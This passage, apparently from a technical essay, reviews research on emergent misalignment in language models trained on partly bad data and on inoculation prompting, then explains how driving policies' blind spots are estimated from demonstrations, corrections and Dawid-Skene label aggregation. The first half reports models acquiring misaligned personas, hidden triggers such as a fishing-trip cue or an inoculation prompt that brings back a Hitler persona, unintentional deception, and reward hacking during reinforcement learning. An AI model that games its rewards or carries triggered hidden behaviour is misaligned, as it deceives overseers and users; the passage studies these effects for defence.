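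Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code the bad share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model's answers to the standard questions still showed no misalignment.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also found that incorrect code did less harm than bad advice in other domains. In their tests of GPT-4o, mixing in incorrect code had no effect on moral alignment, while bad advice about finance, health or law had a noticeable effect only when it made up more than 75% of the mix. The paper contradicts itself about the thresholds, so this is weak support.

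The threshold also depends on the kind of good examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

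The two mixtures probably teach different things. In Wang and colleagues' data, secure and insecure code answered the same kind of request, so the request did not predict which answers would be bad. In Dubiński and colleagues' data, requests for code always got bad answers and other requests got good ones, so the coding context predicted a bad answer. The studies also graded answers differently, so their percentages are hard to compare.

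Another of Dubiński and colleagues' datasets, in which recipes were poisonous only if the dish included fish, comes closer to a rare exception. When GPT-4o was trained with 20% poisonous recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Much smaller shares of bad data can matter on other measures. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to a standard instruction dataset and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Adding 1% bad data lowered the honesty score by 25% in one small model and 8% in another. On a second benchmark, the deception rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 25.7% with no bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, so these erratic results don't establish a threshold.

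The number and choice of bad examples matter too. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5% of that advice, about 295 examples, produced a similar rate. When they estimated each example's influence on the result, removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. A developer can't rely on keeping bad data below a fixed percentage if a few hundred examples have most of the effect.

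The change is also easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues trained a model misaligned by insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 ordinary conversations, which reduced the rate almost to zero on the standard questions and to about 0.4% with the coding prompt.

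### Asking for the behaviour during training

The teacher's request suggests another approach for developers who can't remove the bad examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues published the method in October 2025, at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

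Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. A similar prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect. The researchers also trained a model on a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model answered in French without that line.

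Wichers and colleagues trained a small model only on programming solutions that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four prompts that asked for cheating, the trained model still wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

Prompts that already bring out the behaviour before training tend to work best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of Wichers and colleagues' five comparisons. The small driving model offers a possible explanation. If a prompt raises the chance of pulling over to 90% before training, the log-odds have to rise by only 0.7 to reach 95%, rather than the 9.9 needed without the prompt, so *b* hardly changes.

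Small changes in wording can make a large difference. In a test about flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that requests for harmful advice often fail to produce it, perhaps because the original model refuses. Anthropic notes that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

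Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from the model tying what it learns to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can have this effect. The bad behaviour then disappears when the prompt is removed, but some of the wanted behaviour may disappear too.

An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without this line, but did so nearly every time with it, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected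 characters, also brought the persona back in many answers, though results varied widely between training runs.

### Inoculation at Anthropic and later versions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning (reward hacking) and had become more generally misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

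Anthropic's models trained on their own responses, which included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried both conditions in simpler experiments. With the inoculation prompt still in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Both conditions help explain Anthropic's better results. But Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt, so the 75% to 90% doesn't measure any misalignment that prompt might still trigger.

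In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add the contrast that plain inoculation lacks by leaving some examples uninoculated. They set aside 5% of the data, all known to be clean, and pair it with varied ordinary prompts. They repeat these clean examples until they make up 25% of training, and add a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts of all other examples. On average over six tasks, this stratified version suppressed the bad behaviour better than plain inoculation and kept more of the wanted behaviour. Bad examples misplaced in the clean group made the bad behaviour spread more, but inoculating clean examples did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

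*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares these methods with its own, which uses an invented word as the label. The table gives its results for a Qwen model on a sports-advice task.

| Training method | Bad behaviour when the label is present | Leakage without the label (0 to 1) | Wanted behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9% | 0.285 | 19.3% |
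| Plain inoculation, reworded | 54.8% | 0.645 | 71.7% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Invented word | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Varying the wording of the request restored much of the wanted behaviour but let more of the bad behaviour through. The results also depend on the model. In OLMo, plain inoculation left leakage almost unchanged (0.424 against 0.425) and kept only about half as much of the wanted behaviour as ordinary training.

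Training with an invented word doesn't always confine the behaviour to prompts that use that word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model with an invented word for "quarantine". The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

### How far the comparison with driving holds

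In both fields, a behaviour spreads when the training data don't mark the circumstances that call for it, and contrasting examples help to contain it. But it probably spreads differently in driving. A policy trained only on sensor recordings hasn't learned about fictional villains, so it is more likely to become too cautious in general, or to react to things that look or sound like an ambulance. Some newer driving models start from language models and might inherit more of what those models learned, but the experiments described here tested answers to written questions, not driving.

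Inoculation is also poorly suited to driving. Insecure code is unwanted everywhere, so it helps if a model stops writing it when the label is removed. Yielding to an ambulance is right, but a car trained with a written label such as "an ambulance is near" might stop yielding once the label was removed. A detector would therefore have to supply the label on the road. The label would also have to be correct in the training data, which is difficult if the log doesn't record why the driver pulled over.

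The lesson about testing applies better to driving. The misalignment did not show up on standard questions, but it appeared when a prompt resembled the training data. For a car trained on extra ambulance encounters, ordinary traffic corresponds to the standard questions. An engineer should also test the car around parked ambulances, tow trucks with flashing lights, and sirens on another street. In these cases, the right action may be to drive on.

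## What demonstrations and corrections reveal about a policy's mistakes

Engineers can't stage every test in advance, so they also learn about a policy's mistakes from people who drive the car themselves or watch it drive. How much this feedback can show depends on what counts as a blind spot, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined formally in 2018. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be 0 if action *a* is acceptable in the true state *s*, and 1 if it is not. An observation *o* is a blind spot of the policy π if

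there is a true state *s* with *f*(*s*) = *o* and *A*(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1.

The policy receives the same observation for the ambulance and the white car. That observation is a blind spot if the policy drives on, because driving on is unacceptable beside an ambulance. It would still be a blind spot if the policy always pulled over, because it would then pull over beside a white car, which is also unacceptable.

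Under this definition, an observation is a blind spot whether the action fails in half of the situations that produce it or in one in a million. A system can therefore be certain that an observation is a blind spot and still estimate only a 1% chance that driving on is wrong this time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate the probability that an observation is a blind spot, not the chance that the next action is wrong.

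### One objection outweighs many approvals

If a reliable person calls the policy's action unacceptable even once, the observation is a blind spot, however many approvals came before. No number of approvals can prove that an observation isn't a blind spot, because the next large white vehicle could be an ambulance. If 1% of large white vehicles are ambulances, the chance of having met none falls to 5% after about 300 encounters, or about 3,000 if only one in 1,000 is an ambulance.

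Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term *state-representation noise* for the conflicting judgments that one observation receives when several true states look the same to the system.

*Action-mismatch noise* arises when the system has data only on what a person did and must infer whether that person would accept the action it planned. When the two actions differ, the system records a possible mistake even if both are fine, as with the driver who gives a large vehicle more room on a wide road. This makes safe observations look dangerous. State-representation noise can have the opposite effect and make a blind spot look safe.

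Car makers can collect mismatches between their software and human drivers on a huge scale. In a statement about 2017 published by the trade outlet Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that data from its customers' cars let it compare its self-driving features with how people actually drive. Such a comparison can't show which differences are mistakes.

### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

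Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared several ways of collecting feedback. All of them carry state-representation noise.

| Feedback | What the person does | Action-mismatch noise | Where the situations come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | Judges the policy's action in randomly chosen situations | No | Anywhere |
| Demonstrations alone | Performs the task | Yes | The person's own driving |
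| Demonstrations with review | Performs the task, then judges the policy's action at each mismatch | No | The person's own driving |
| Corrections | Watches the policy and takes over when its action is unacceptable | No | The policy's driving, up to each takeover |

They also tested random states in which the system saw only the person's action, which brings the mismatch noise back. Random states were a baseline for comparison, since people don't normally give feedback on randomly chosen situations. Such feedback can be quick to collect in a simulator, though. In *CueLearner* (2025), researchers judged whether a simulated robot's action was right or should turn one way or the other, and produced 500 labels in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. Judging traffic would probably take longer. In their survey of robot learning, Gao and colleagues also note that people find it hard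 to say what a robot should have done when they are not controlling it.

Demonstrations usually take the least effort, because the person only has to drive. A review also requires a judgement for every mismatch. Corrections require someone to watch constantly, predict where the car is heading and react in time. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes this as a significant mental burden. In the paper's trial with a simulated car, the person controlled the car for 29% to 69% of the 10,000 training steps, depending on the method.

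### Strict and lenient oracles

The feedback also depends on how much error the person tolerates. A strict driving instructor might take the wheel whenever the car leaves the ideal line, while a lenient one might wait until the car is about to block an ambulance.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated both kinds of oracle. They calculated how much long-run reward each action in each state would lose compared with the best action in that state. The strict oracle accepted only the best action, while the lenient oracle accepted any action whose loss fell below a cutoff, set at the 95th percentile of all losses in one test game and the 70th in the other.

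Changing the cutoff changes which observations count as blind spots. Under a strict oracle there are many blind spots, and a mismatch is good evidence of one, so demonstrations and corrections provide similar information. Under a lenient oracle there are fewer blind spots and far more harmless mismatches. Corrections are then more informative than demonstrations, because the oracle lets the policy get closer to danger before stepping in.

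### Takeovers that come late or for no good reason

The simulated oracle objected instantly and never by mistake. Real supervisors are less reliable, which matters a lot when one objection is enough to mark an observation as unsafe. If a supervisor interrupts needlessly in one encounter out of 200, a safe observation has a 39% chance of at least one objection after 100 encounters.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. Only a tiny fraction of the operators' takeovers were for safety reasons. In simulations of what the car would have done without the operator, more than 99.9% of cases ended without contact. A system that treated every takeover as proof of a blind spot would therefore raise many false alarms. Some of the car's simulated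 actions could still have been unacceptable, since a car can block an ambulance without touching it.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recorded takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. About 36% of the problems in the raw logs concerned navigation, such as missing a right turn, and another 34% concerned lane changes. Ren and colleagues note that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan is reasonable, and sometimes react only after the car should already have changed course. When the driver reacts late, the system may wrongly identify what the car was doing at the moment of takeover as the mistake, rather than what it did earlier.

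### Dangerous situations that never enter the data

Good drivers avoid trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of it. A driver who hears a siren early pulls over long before the ambulance arrives. The log then has no example of an ambulance stuck behind a car that is still in its lane, which is the situation a policy will reach if it doesn't pull over.

The same gap occurs in robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published 200-second recording of a simulated four-legged robot walking. None of its 10,000 rows contains a fall, so a model trained on it has no examples of falling.

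Reviewing the mismatches doesn't fill this gap and can make things worse. In the unreviewed log, the driver pulls over while the ambulance is still far away and the policy would have carried on. The system marks the mismatch as a possible blind spot and asks for help early. If a lenient reviewer decides that carrying on was acceptable at that distance, the system no longer asks for help and drives on into a situation it has no data about. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this in both of their games when the oracle was lenient, because the noise in the mismatches had made the system overcautious, which happened to protect it.

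Corrections record situations closer to the danger because the policy is driving, but they end at the takeover. In one of the games, this left the system unprepared when a round began close to a blind spot. A car trained this way would be similarly unprepared if it pulled out of a parking space directly in front of an ambulance.

### Extending corrections beyond the moment of takeover

In the 2020 journal version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the correction data to estimate how each action changes the observation. From each takeover, they then predict the next few observations the policy would have reached if the supervisor had not stepped in, and mark those as unacceptable too. If a supervisor takes over three seconds before the car would block an ambulance, the system can learn about those three seconds without the policy having to drive them.

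The method was compared with an experiment in which nobody stopped the policy, which would be unsafe on a real road. In one game, the predicted labels led to about the same performance as the data from that experiment. In the other, they brought performance closer to that of a system that always asks for help. However, the prediction may extend the objection to safe observations, which would make the system too cautious.

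Schwall and colleagues use a more detailed version of this idea. They run the car's actual software from the moment of takeover and, if the simulated car would overlap with another road user, model how that person would have reacted. They found 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones in the whole dataset, so a record of only what actually happened would have missed most of the contacts in the study.

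Cai and colleagues use predicted situations to retrain the policy itself. When a person intervenes, the system assumes they would prefer the same correction to the policy's action in each of the next *L* predicted states. The gap between the person's performance and the policy's is then at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits. Looking further ahead lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref, because a correction that is right now may be wrong a second later. In the driving simulator, the best *L* was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

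With human supervisors, the resulting policy completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative, and it needed less human driving during training. The researchers assume that the person always knows the best action, and they tested the method only in simulation. Like any retraining, the method would not help with white vehicles that the policy can't tell apart.

Labels can also cover the time before a takeover, when the mistake began. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that a policy trained only on what happens after a takeover learns to leave thin safety margins. They add the second before the takeover to the training data. Nobody has demonstrated the right action for that second, so they train the model to write a warning instead. Together with further training in reconstructed scenes, this raised the average time to collision by 11.76%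 over an existing model. Their supervisor was a program with full access to the simulator's data, so it had none of a human driver's delays.

Ren and colleagues account for those delays by shifting the driver's recorded manoeuvre 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also add variations on the car's own plans, in case the takeover was unnecessary. A trained model scores all of these paths. If one scores clearly higher than the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover, it becomes the new training target.

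The researchers tested the results on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real takeovers. The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of them, a policy that copied the recordings directly in 75.30%, and the researchers' policy in 81.60%. Direct copying lowered success when another car cut in, from 86.94% to 84.90%. When the researchers dropped the time limit and the required margin, they replaced 78% of the recorded targets instead of 34%, and success fell by about two percentage points. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths in these tests, so they couldn't react to the car's new behaviour.

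*TakeAD* (2025) also starts by imitating expert takeovers, then tunes the policy on preferences drawn from them. Ren and colleagues trained their scoring model with preferences of this kind, which treat the recorded path as the better one. The success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for their own method on the same scenes. Late or needless takeovers probably explain part of the difference.

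### Adding a few corrections to demonstrations

A developer who already has demonstrations can ask for a short monitoring session to cover some of the missing situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues held the number of demonstration labels at 250 in one game and 1,000 in the other, and added growing numbers of corrections. The system performed better in both games. In the first, it also became considerably better at recognising blind spots among the observations it had data on. Some of the gain may come from having more labels. But corrections also show clearly whether the policy's own actions were acceptable, which makes the ambiguous mismatches easier to interpret.

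### When imperfect experts help

The original method assumed a perfect expert and a policy that was perfect in the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2020 paper that relaxing both assumptions helped, though the detailed results are more mixed.

With 50,000 labels in one game, the system correctly sorted 47.7% of observations into safe ones and blind spots when the expert was perfect, and 92.9% when an imperfect expert chose at random among the acceptable actions. A perfect expert never disagrees with the policy where the real world matches the simulator, but sometimes does in other safe places. The sorting algorithm had mistaken this difference for the boundary between safe observations and blind spots. The imperfect expert disagreed occasionally everywhere and much more often at blind spots, so the algorithm could find the real boundary. With few labels,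 however, the imperfect expert made the sorting less accurate.

Although the system sorted better, it now underestimated how common blind spots were and asked for help too rarely, so its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. An imperfect simulator policy disagreed with the expert more often, which made the system more cautious and raised its reward, but the system also asked for help much more often. Using a perfect expert for a third of the labels, to estimate how common blind spots are, and an imperfect expert for the rest gave better results than using the imperfect expert alone.

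Even the imperfect expert never did anything unacceptable, so it resembles a driver who varies between good options. The result doesn't extend to a distracted driver who drives on and blocks an ambulance. If the policy would also have driven on, its action matches the driver's, and the system records the mistake as evidence that driving on is safe.

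## Estimating the chance of a mistake from mixed labels

After a period of demonstrations or corrections, the system has a list of observations, each with several labels that mark the policy's action as acceptable or unacceptable. Many observations have both kinds of label. Settling these by majority vote fails on blind spots. In an example from MIT News, a car acts correctly nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation, so most of the labels are "acceptable" and a majority vote classes the situation as safe.

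Collecting more labels makes this worse. Suppose the policy's action is unacceptable in 30% of the encounters that produce one observation. With ten labels, there is about a 5% chance that more than half are "unacceptable". With a hundred, the chance is almost zero. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a majority vote converges on the right answer as labellers are added if, for every class, their labels are right more than half the time on average. Blind spots usually break this condition, because the policy's action is acceptable in most of the encounters that produce the observation.

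### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an older method from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often errors enter patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their expectation maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates to work out the most likely answers, and repeats the two steps to improve both estimates.

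For blind spots, the unknown answer is whether an observation is a blind spot or safe. Let *b* be the number of "unacceptable" labels on an observation, *g* the number of "acceptable" ones, and *q* the estimated probability that the observation is a blind spot. The algorithm starts from the label averages:

*q* = *b* / (*b* + *g*).

It then estimates three rates that all observations share. The base rate *r* is the proportion of observations that are blind spots, *u* is how often a blind spot draws an "unacceptable" label, and *v* is how often a safe observation draws one:

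*r* = the average of *q*

*u* = Σ *q* × *b* / Σ *q* × (*b* + *g*)

*v* = Σ (1 − *q*) × *b* / Σ (1 − *q*) × (*b* + *g*).

The sums run over all observations. One with *q* = 0.4 counts as 40% of a blind spot and 60% of a safe observation. The algorithm uses these rates to recompute *q* for every observation by Bayes' rule:

*q* = *r* *u*ᵇ (1 − *u*)ᵍ / [*r* *u*ᵇ (1 − *u*)ᵍ + (1 − *r*) *v*ᵇ (1 − *v*)ᵍ].

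EM repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe it as a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. They give each person a separate table of error rates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use one table for all labels, because much of the conflict comes from facts hidden from the car rather than from differences between people. They chose the algorithm because it has few parameters, copes with sparse data and had done consistently well in earlier comparisons.

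For example, suppose a small log has 100 observations with ten labels each. Of these observations, 70 have no "unacceptable" labels, 20 have one, 6 have four, and 4 have five. The table shows the estimates over three rounds.

| Round | *r* | *u* | *v* | *q* with one "unacceptable" | *q* with four | *q* with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 33.8% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
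| 2 | 10.2% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 42.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

None of the 100 observations has a majority of "unacceptable" labels, so a majority vote would not class any of them as a blind spot. The algorithm finds ten with far more "unacceptable" labels than the rest, and treats the single "unacceptable" labels elsewhere as noise.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid-Skene with majority voting in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels. The gap grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when the simulated labellers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, which is the usual pattern with blind spots.

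### What nine good labels and one bad one mean

The last step is easier to follow with round numbers. Assume that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that the algorithm has settled on these error rates:

| True kind of observation | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 70% | 30% |
| Safe | 95% | 5% |

For an observation with one "unacceptable" label in ten, the blind-spot term is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.0012. The safe term is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.0284. The probability of a blind spot is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0284), which is about 4%.

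| "Unacceptable" labels out of ten | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 96% |

Changing one label from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" multiplies the odds of a blind spot by about eight. Three "unacceptable" labels out of ten are therefore strong evidence of a blind spot, even though the observation would count as safe under a majority vote.

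With these rates, the algorithm also classifies the nine-out-of-ten situation as safe. MIT News reports that the algorithm can learn to mark such a situation as a blind spot, but whether it does depends on its estimated rates. If safe observations received an "unacceptable" label only 0.1% of the time and blind spots 10% of the time, the same ten labels would give an 81% probability of a blind spot.

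Corrections are a special case because the person judges the policy's own action, so a safe observation should never draw an "unacceptable" label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix *v* at zero, and a single objection makes *q* equal to 1. With no objections, the formula becomes

*q* = *r*(1 − *u*)ᵍ / [*r*(1 − *u*)ᵍ + 1 − *r*].

If 10% of observations are blind spots and these draw objections 10% of the time, an observation approved ten times in a row still has about a 4% chance of being a blind spot. Thirty approvals in a row lower the chance to about 0.5%.

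Corrections can also be used to roughly estimate the chance that the next action is wrong. If people object exactly when the action is unacceptable, that chance is *q* × *u*, which is about 0.4% after ten approvals and 10% after any objection. With demonstrations, *u* also includes harmless mismatches, so the product would overstate the chance of a mistake.

Fixing *v* at zero can reverse the result. Suppose 100 observations have ten labels each, and ten of the observations have one objection while the other ninety have none. If all 100 were the same kind of observation and drew objections 1% of the time, about nine would have exactly one objection. The labels are therefore consistent with a single group, and the unconstrained algorithm gives every observation a probability below 1% of being a blind spot. With *v* fixed at zero, all ten objections must come from blind spots. If the algorithm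 runs long enough, it converges on treating all 100 observations as blind spots that draw objections 1% of the time.

If every large white vehicle has a 1% chance of being an ambulance, all 100 observations are blind spots, but if the supervisor interrupts needlessly 1% of the time, perhaps none are. The labels fit both explanations, so an engineer has to use knowledge of the supervisor to choose between them.

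### Extending the estimates to situations without labels

Dawid-Skene gives a probability only for observations that have labels. To cover the others, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest. This is a classifier that combines many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. The forest learns to predict from an observation whether Dawid-Skene marked it as a blind spot, and observations marked with more confidence get more weight in training. MIT News compares the result to a heat map that covers every situation from the system's original training.

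The forest can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. A car that can't recognise an ambulance may still detect its size and colour, so the forest can learn that continuing to drive beside large white vehicles is risky. If blind spots were scattered at random, labels for one observation wouldn't help the forest predict blind spots in others.

Blind spots are usually rare, so a forest could be highly accurate by classifying everything as safe. The researchers set aside 30% of the data, then repeat the blind-spot examples in the rest until the two classes are the same size. They choose the forest's settings by random search and compare them using three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two-thirds of the data and tests on the remaining third, repeating until each third has been used for testing.

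Training on balanced data makes blind spots look too common, as with the oversampled exceptions discussed earlier. The researchers correct for this by adjusting the score threshold above which the forest flags an observation as a blind spot. They try different thresholds on held-out data and keep the one that flags the same share of observations as the base rate from Dawid-Skene. If that base rate is 10% and the held-out data contain 300 observations, they choose the threshold that flags 30.

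This procedure corrects the number of flags but does not fully calibrate the forest. A score of 0.8 may still not mean an 80% chance of a blind spot, and the 30 flagged observations may not be the right ones. Any error in the estimated base rate also affects the threshold. If the true rate is 20%, a threshold set for 10% will miss at least half of the blind spots, even if the forest ranks every observation perfectly.

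### Tests in Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in modified versions of two simple video games. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle left or right to catch falling fruit. The policy's input is the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. In the simulator, the reward increases as the paddle gets closer to the fruit.

In the version that represented the real world, the left half of the screen worked as before, but some of the fruit on the right was bad. The reward increased with distance from bad fruit, with a 100-point penalty for standing directly beneath it. The policy couldn't observe whether falling fruit was good or bad, so it moved towards all of it.

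In FlappyBird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The policy observes the heights of the upper pipe, lower pipe and bird, the bird's speed, and the distance to the pipes. In the simulator, it earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing and gains a small bonus for flying high. The real-world version has steel and copper pipes, but the policy's observations don't include the material. Low copper pipes can cause heavy wind, so the policy loses 100 points for flying high near them.

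Both games fit the forest's assumption that blind spots are related to what the policy observes. In Catcher, all the bad fruit falls on the right, and the policy observes the fruit's position. In FlappyBird, the danger depends partly on the heights of the bird and the pipes, which the policy also observes. A real car's blind spots may be much less closely related to its observations.

The researchers compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote and with a version that passed every raw label to the classifier. They used feedback that included only the expert's action, since such labels are the hardest to interpret. With randomly chosen states in Catcher, Dawid-Skene did much better than both alternatives, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. The majority vote labeled most states safe, and the raw labels gave a poor estimate of how common blind spots were.

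The advantage was smaller with demonstrations. Dawid-Skene still did well against both alternatives when the oracle was strict. With a lenient oracle, harmless mismatches were so common that it only equalled the majority vote, though it remained much better than using every label. The results in FlappyBird were similar.

The measure in these comparisons is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are blind spots, and recall is the share of blind spots that the system flags:

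F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are 80 blind spots and the system flags 100 observations, 60 of which are blind spots, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.67. The next table gives the F1 scores in Catcher for each kind of feedback when Dawid-Skene is used. Observations are "seen" if they appeared in the feedback and "unseen" otherwise.

| Feedback | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
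|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Random states gave almost perfect results with a strict oracle, even when the system had to infer mistakes from mismatches. Demonstrations and corrections scored below 0.5 with the same oracle. The kind of label mattered less here than where the labels came from, since demonstrations and corrections both miss many blind spots.

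With a lenient oracle, corrections scored 0.636 on seen observations, while the two kinds of demonstrations scored 0.084 and 0.209. A lenient oracle's corrections cover more of the dangerous states. Reviewing the mismatches lowered the score because it removed most of the "unacceptable" labels, which made blind spots look rarer than they were.

### How many labels each observation needs

The algorithm has to estimate *r*, *u* and *v* without knowing which observations are blind spots. With too few labels per observation, different sets of rates fit the data equally well.

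Suppose every observation has exactly two labels. If 10% are blind spots, *u* is 30% and *v* is 5%, then 86.1% of observations will have no "unacceptable" labels, 12.8% will have one and 1.1% will have two. The same percentages result if half of all observations are blind spots, *u* is 15% and *v* is zero, so collecting more observations with two labels each would not show which set of rates is right. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives two classes with two labels per observation as a standard case in which even unlimited data cannot recover the true rates.

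A third label can distinguish the two explanations. All three labels would be "unacceptable" for 0.28% of observations in the first case and 0.17% in the second. The difference is only about 11 observations in 10,000, so an engineer would still need a lot of data to tell them apart.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove the general rule behind this example in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*. Any mixture of *m* classes can be identified from 2*m* − 1 labels per item, while 2*m* − 2 can fail, so two classes require three labels. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) traces the condition for yes-or-no labels back to Teicher's 1963 work. With corrections, *v* is already fixed, so two labels per observation are enough in principle.

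Labels alone also can't show which group is safe, because swapping the groups' names fits the data equally well. Starting from the label averages usually settles this, since the group with more objections then becomes the blind-spot group. *Multi-Agent Fact Checking* (2025) notes that mathematical guarantees for EM versions of Dawid-Skene also depend on a sufficiently accurate starting point. *LADDER* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to feedback with a single label per item, finds that its gains depend on the starting values and on what other information is available.

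Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting can also disappear when labels are scarce. On yes-or-no datasets with fewer than five labels per item, Singer and colleagues found that Dawid-Skene recovered 68.1% of the rarer class and majority voting recovered 68.6%. Only two datasets met this condition, so the comparison is weak, but the result fits the theory.

Catcher has a limited number of positions, so the same observation can come up many times. Scarce labels are a more serious problem for a car with cameras, because two camera images are almost never identical. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar observations before combining their labels. Larger groups provide more labels but may mix blind spots with safe observations that the policy could tell apart, so the estimate depends on how the engineer groups the observations.

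### More than two kinds of observation

The formulas also assume that all safe observations receive objections at the same rate. The perfect expert in the last section broke this assumption by disagreeing with the policy in only some safe places. In Catcher, the algorithm therefore put the left side of the screen in one class and nearly everything else in the other.

The forest ranked observations much better with the imperfect expert, which avoided this problem. The area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random blind spot above a random safe observation, was 0.96 with the imperfect expert and 0.6 with the perfect one, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

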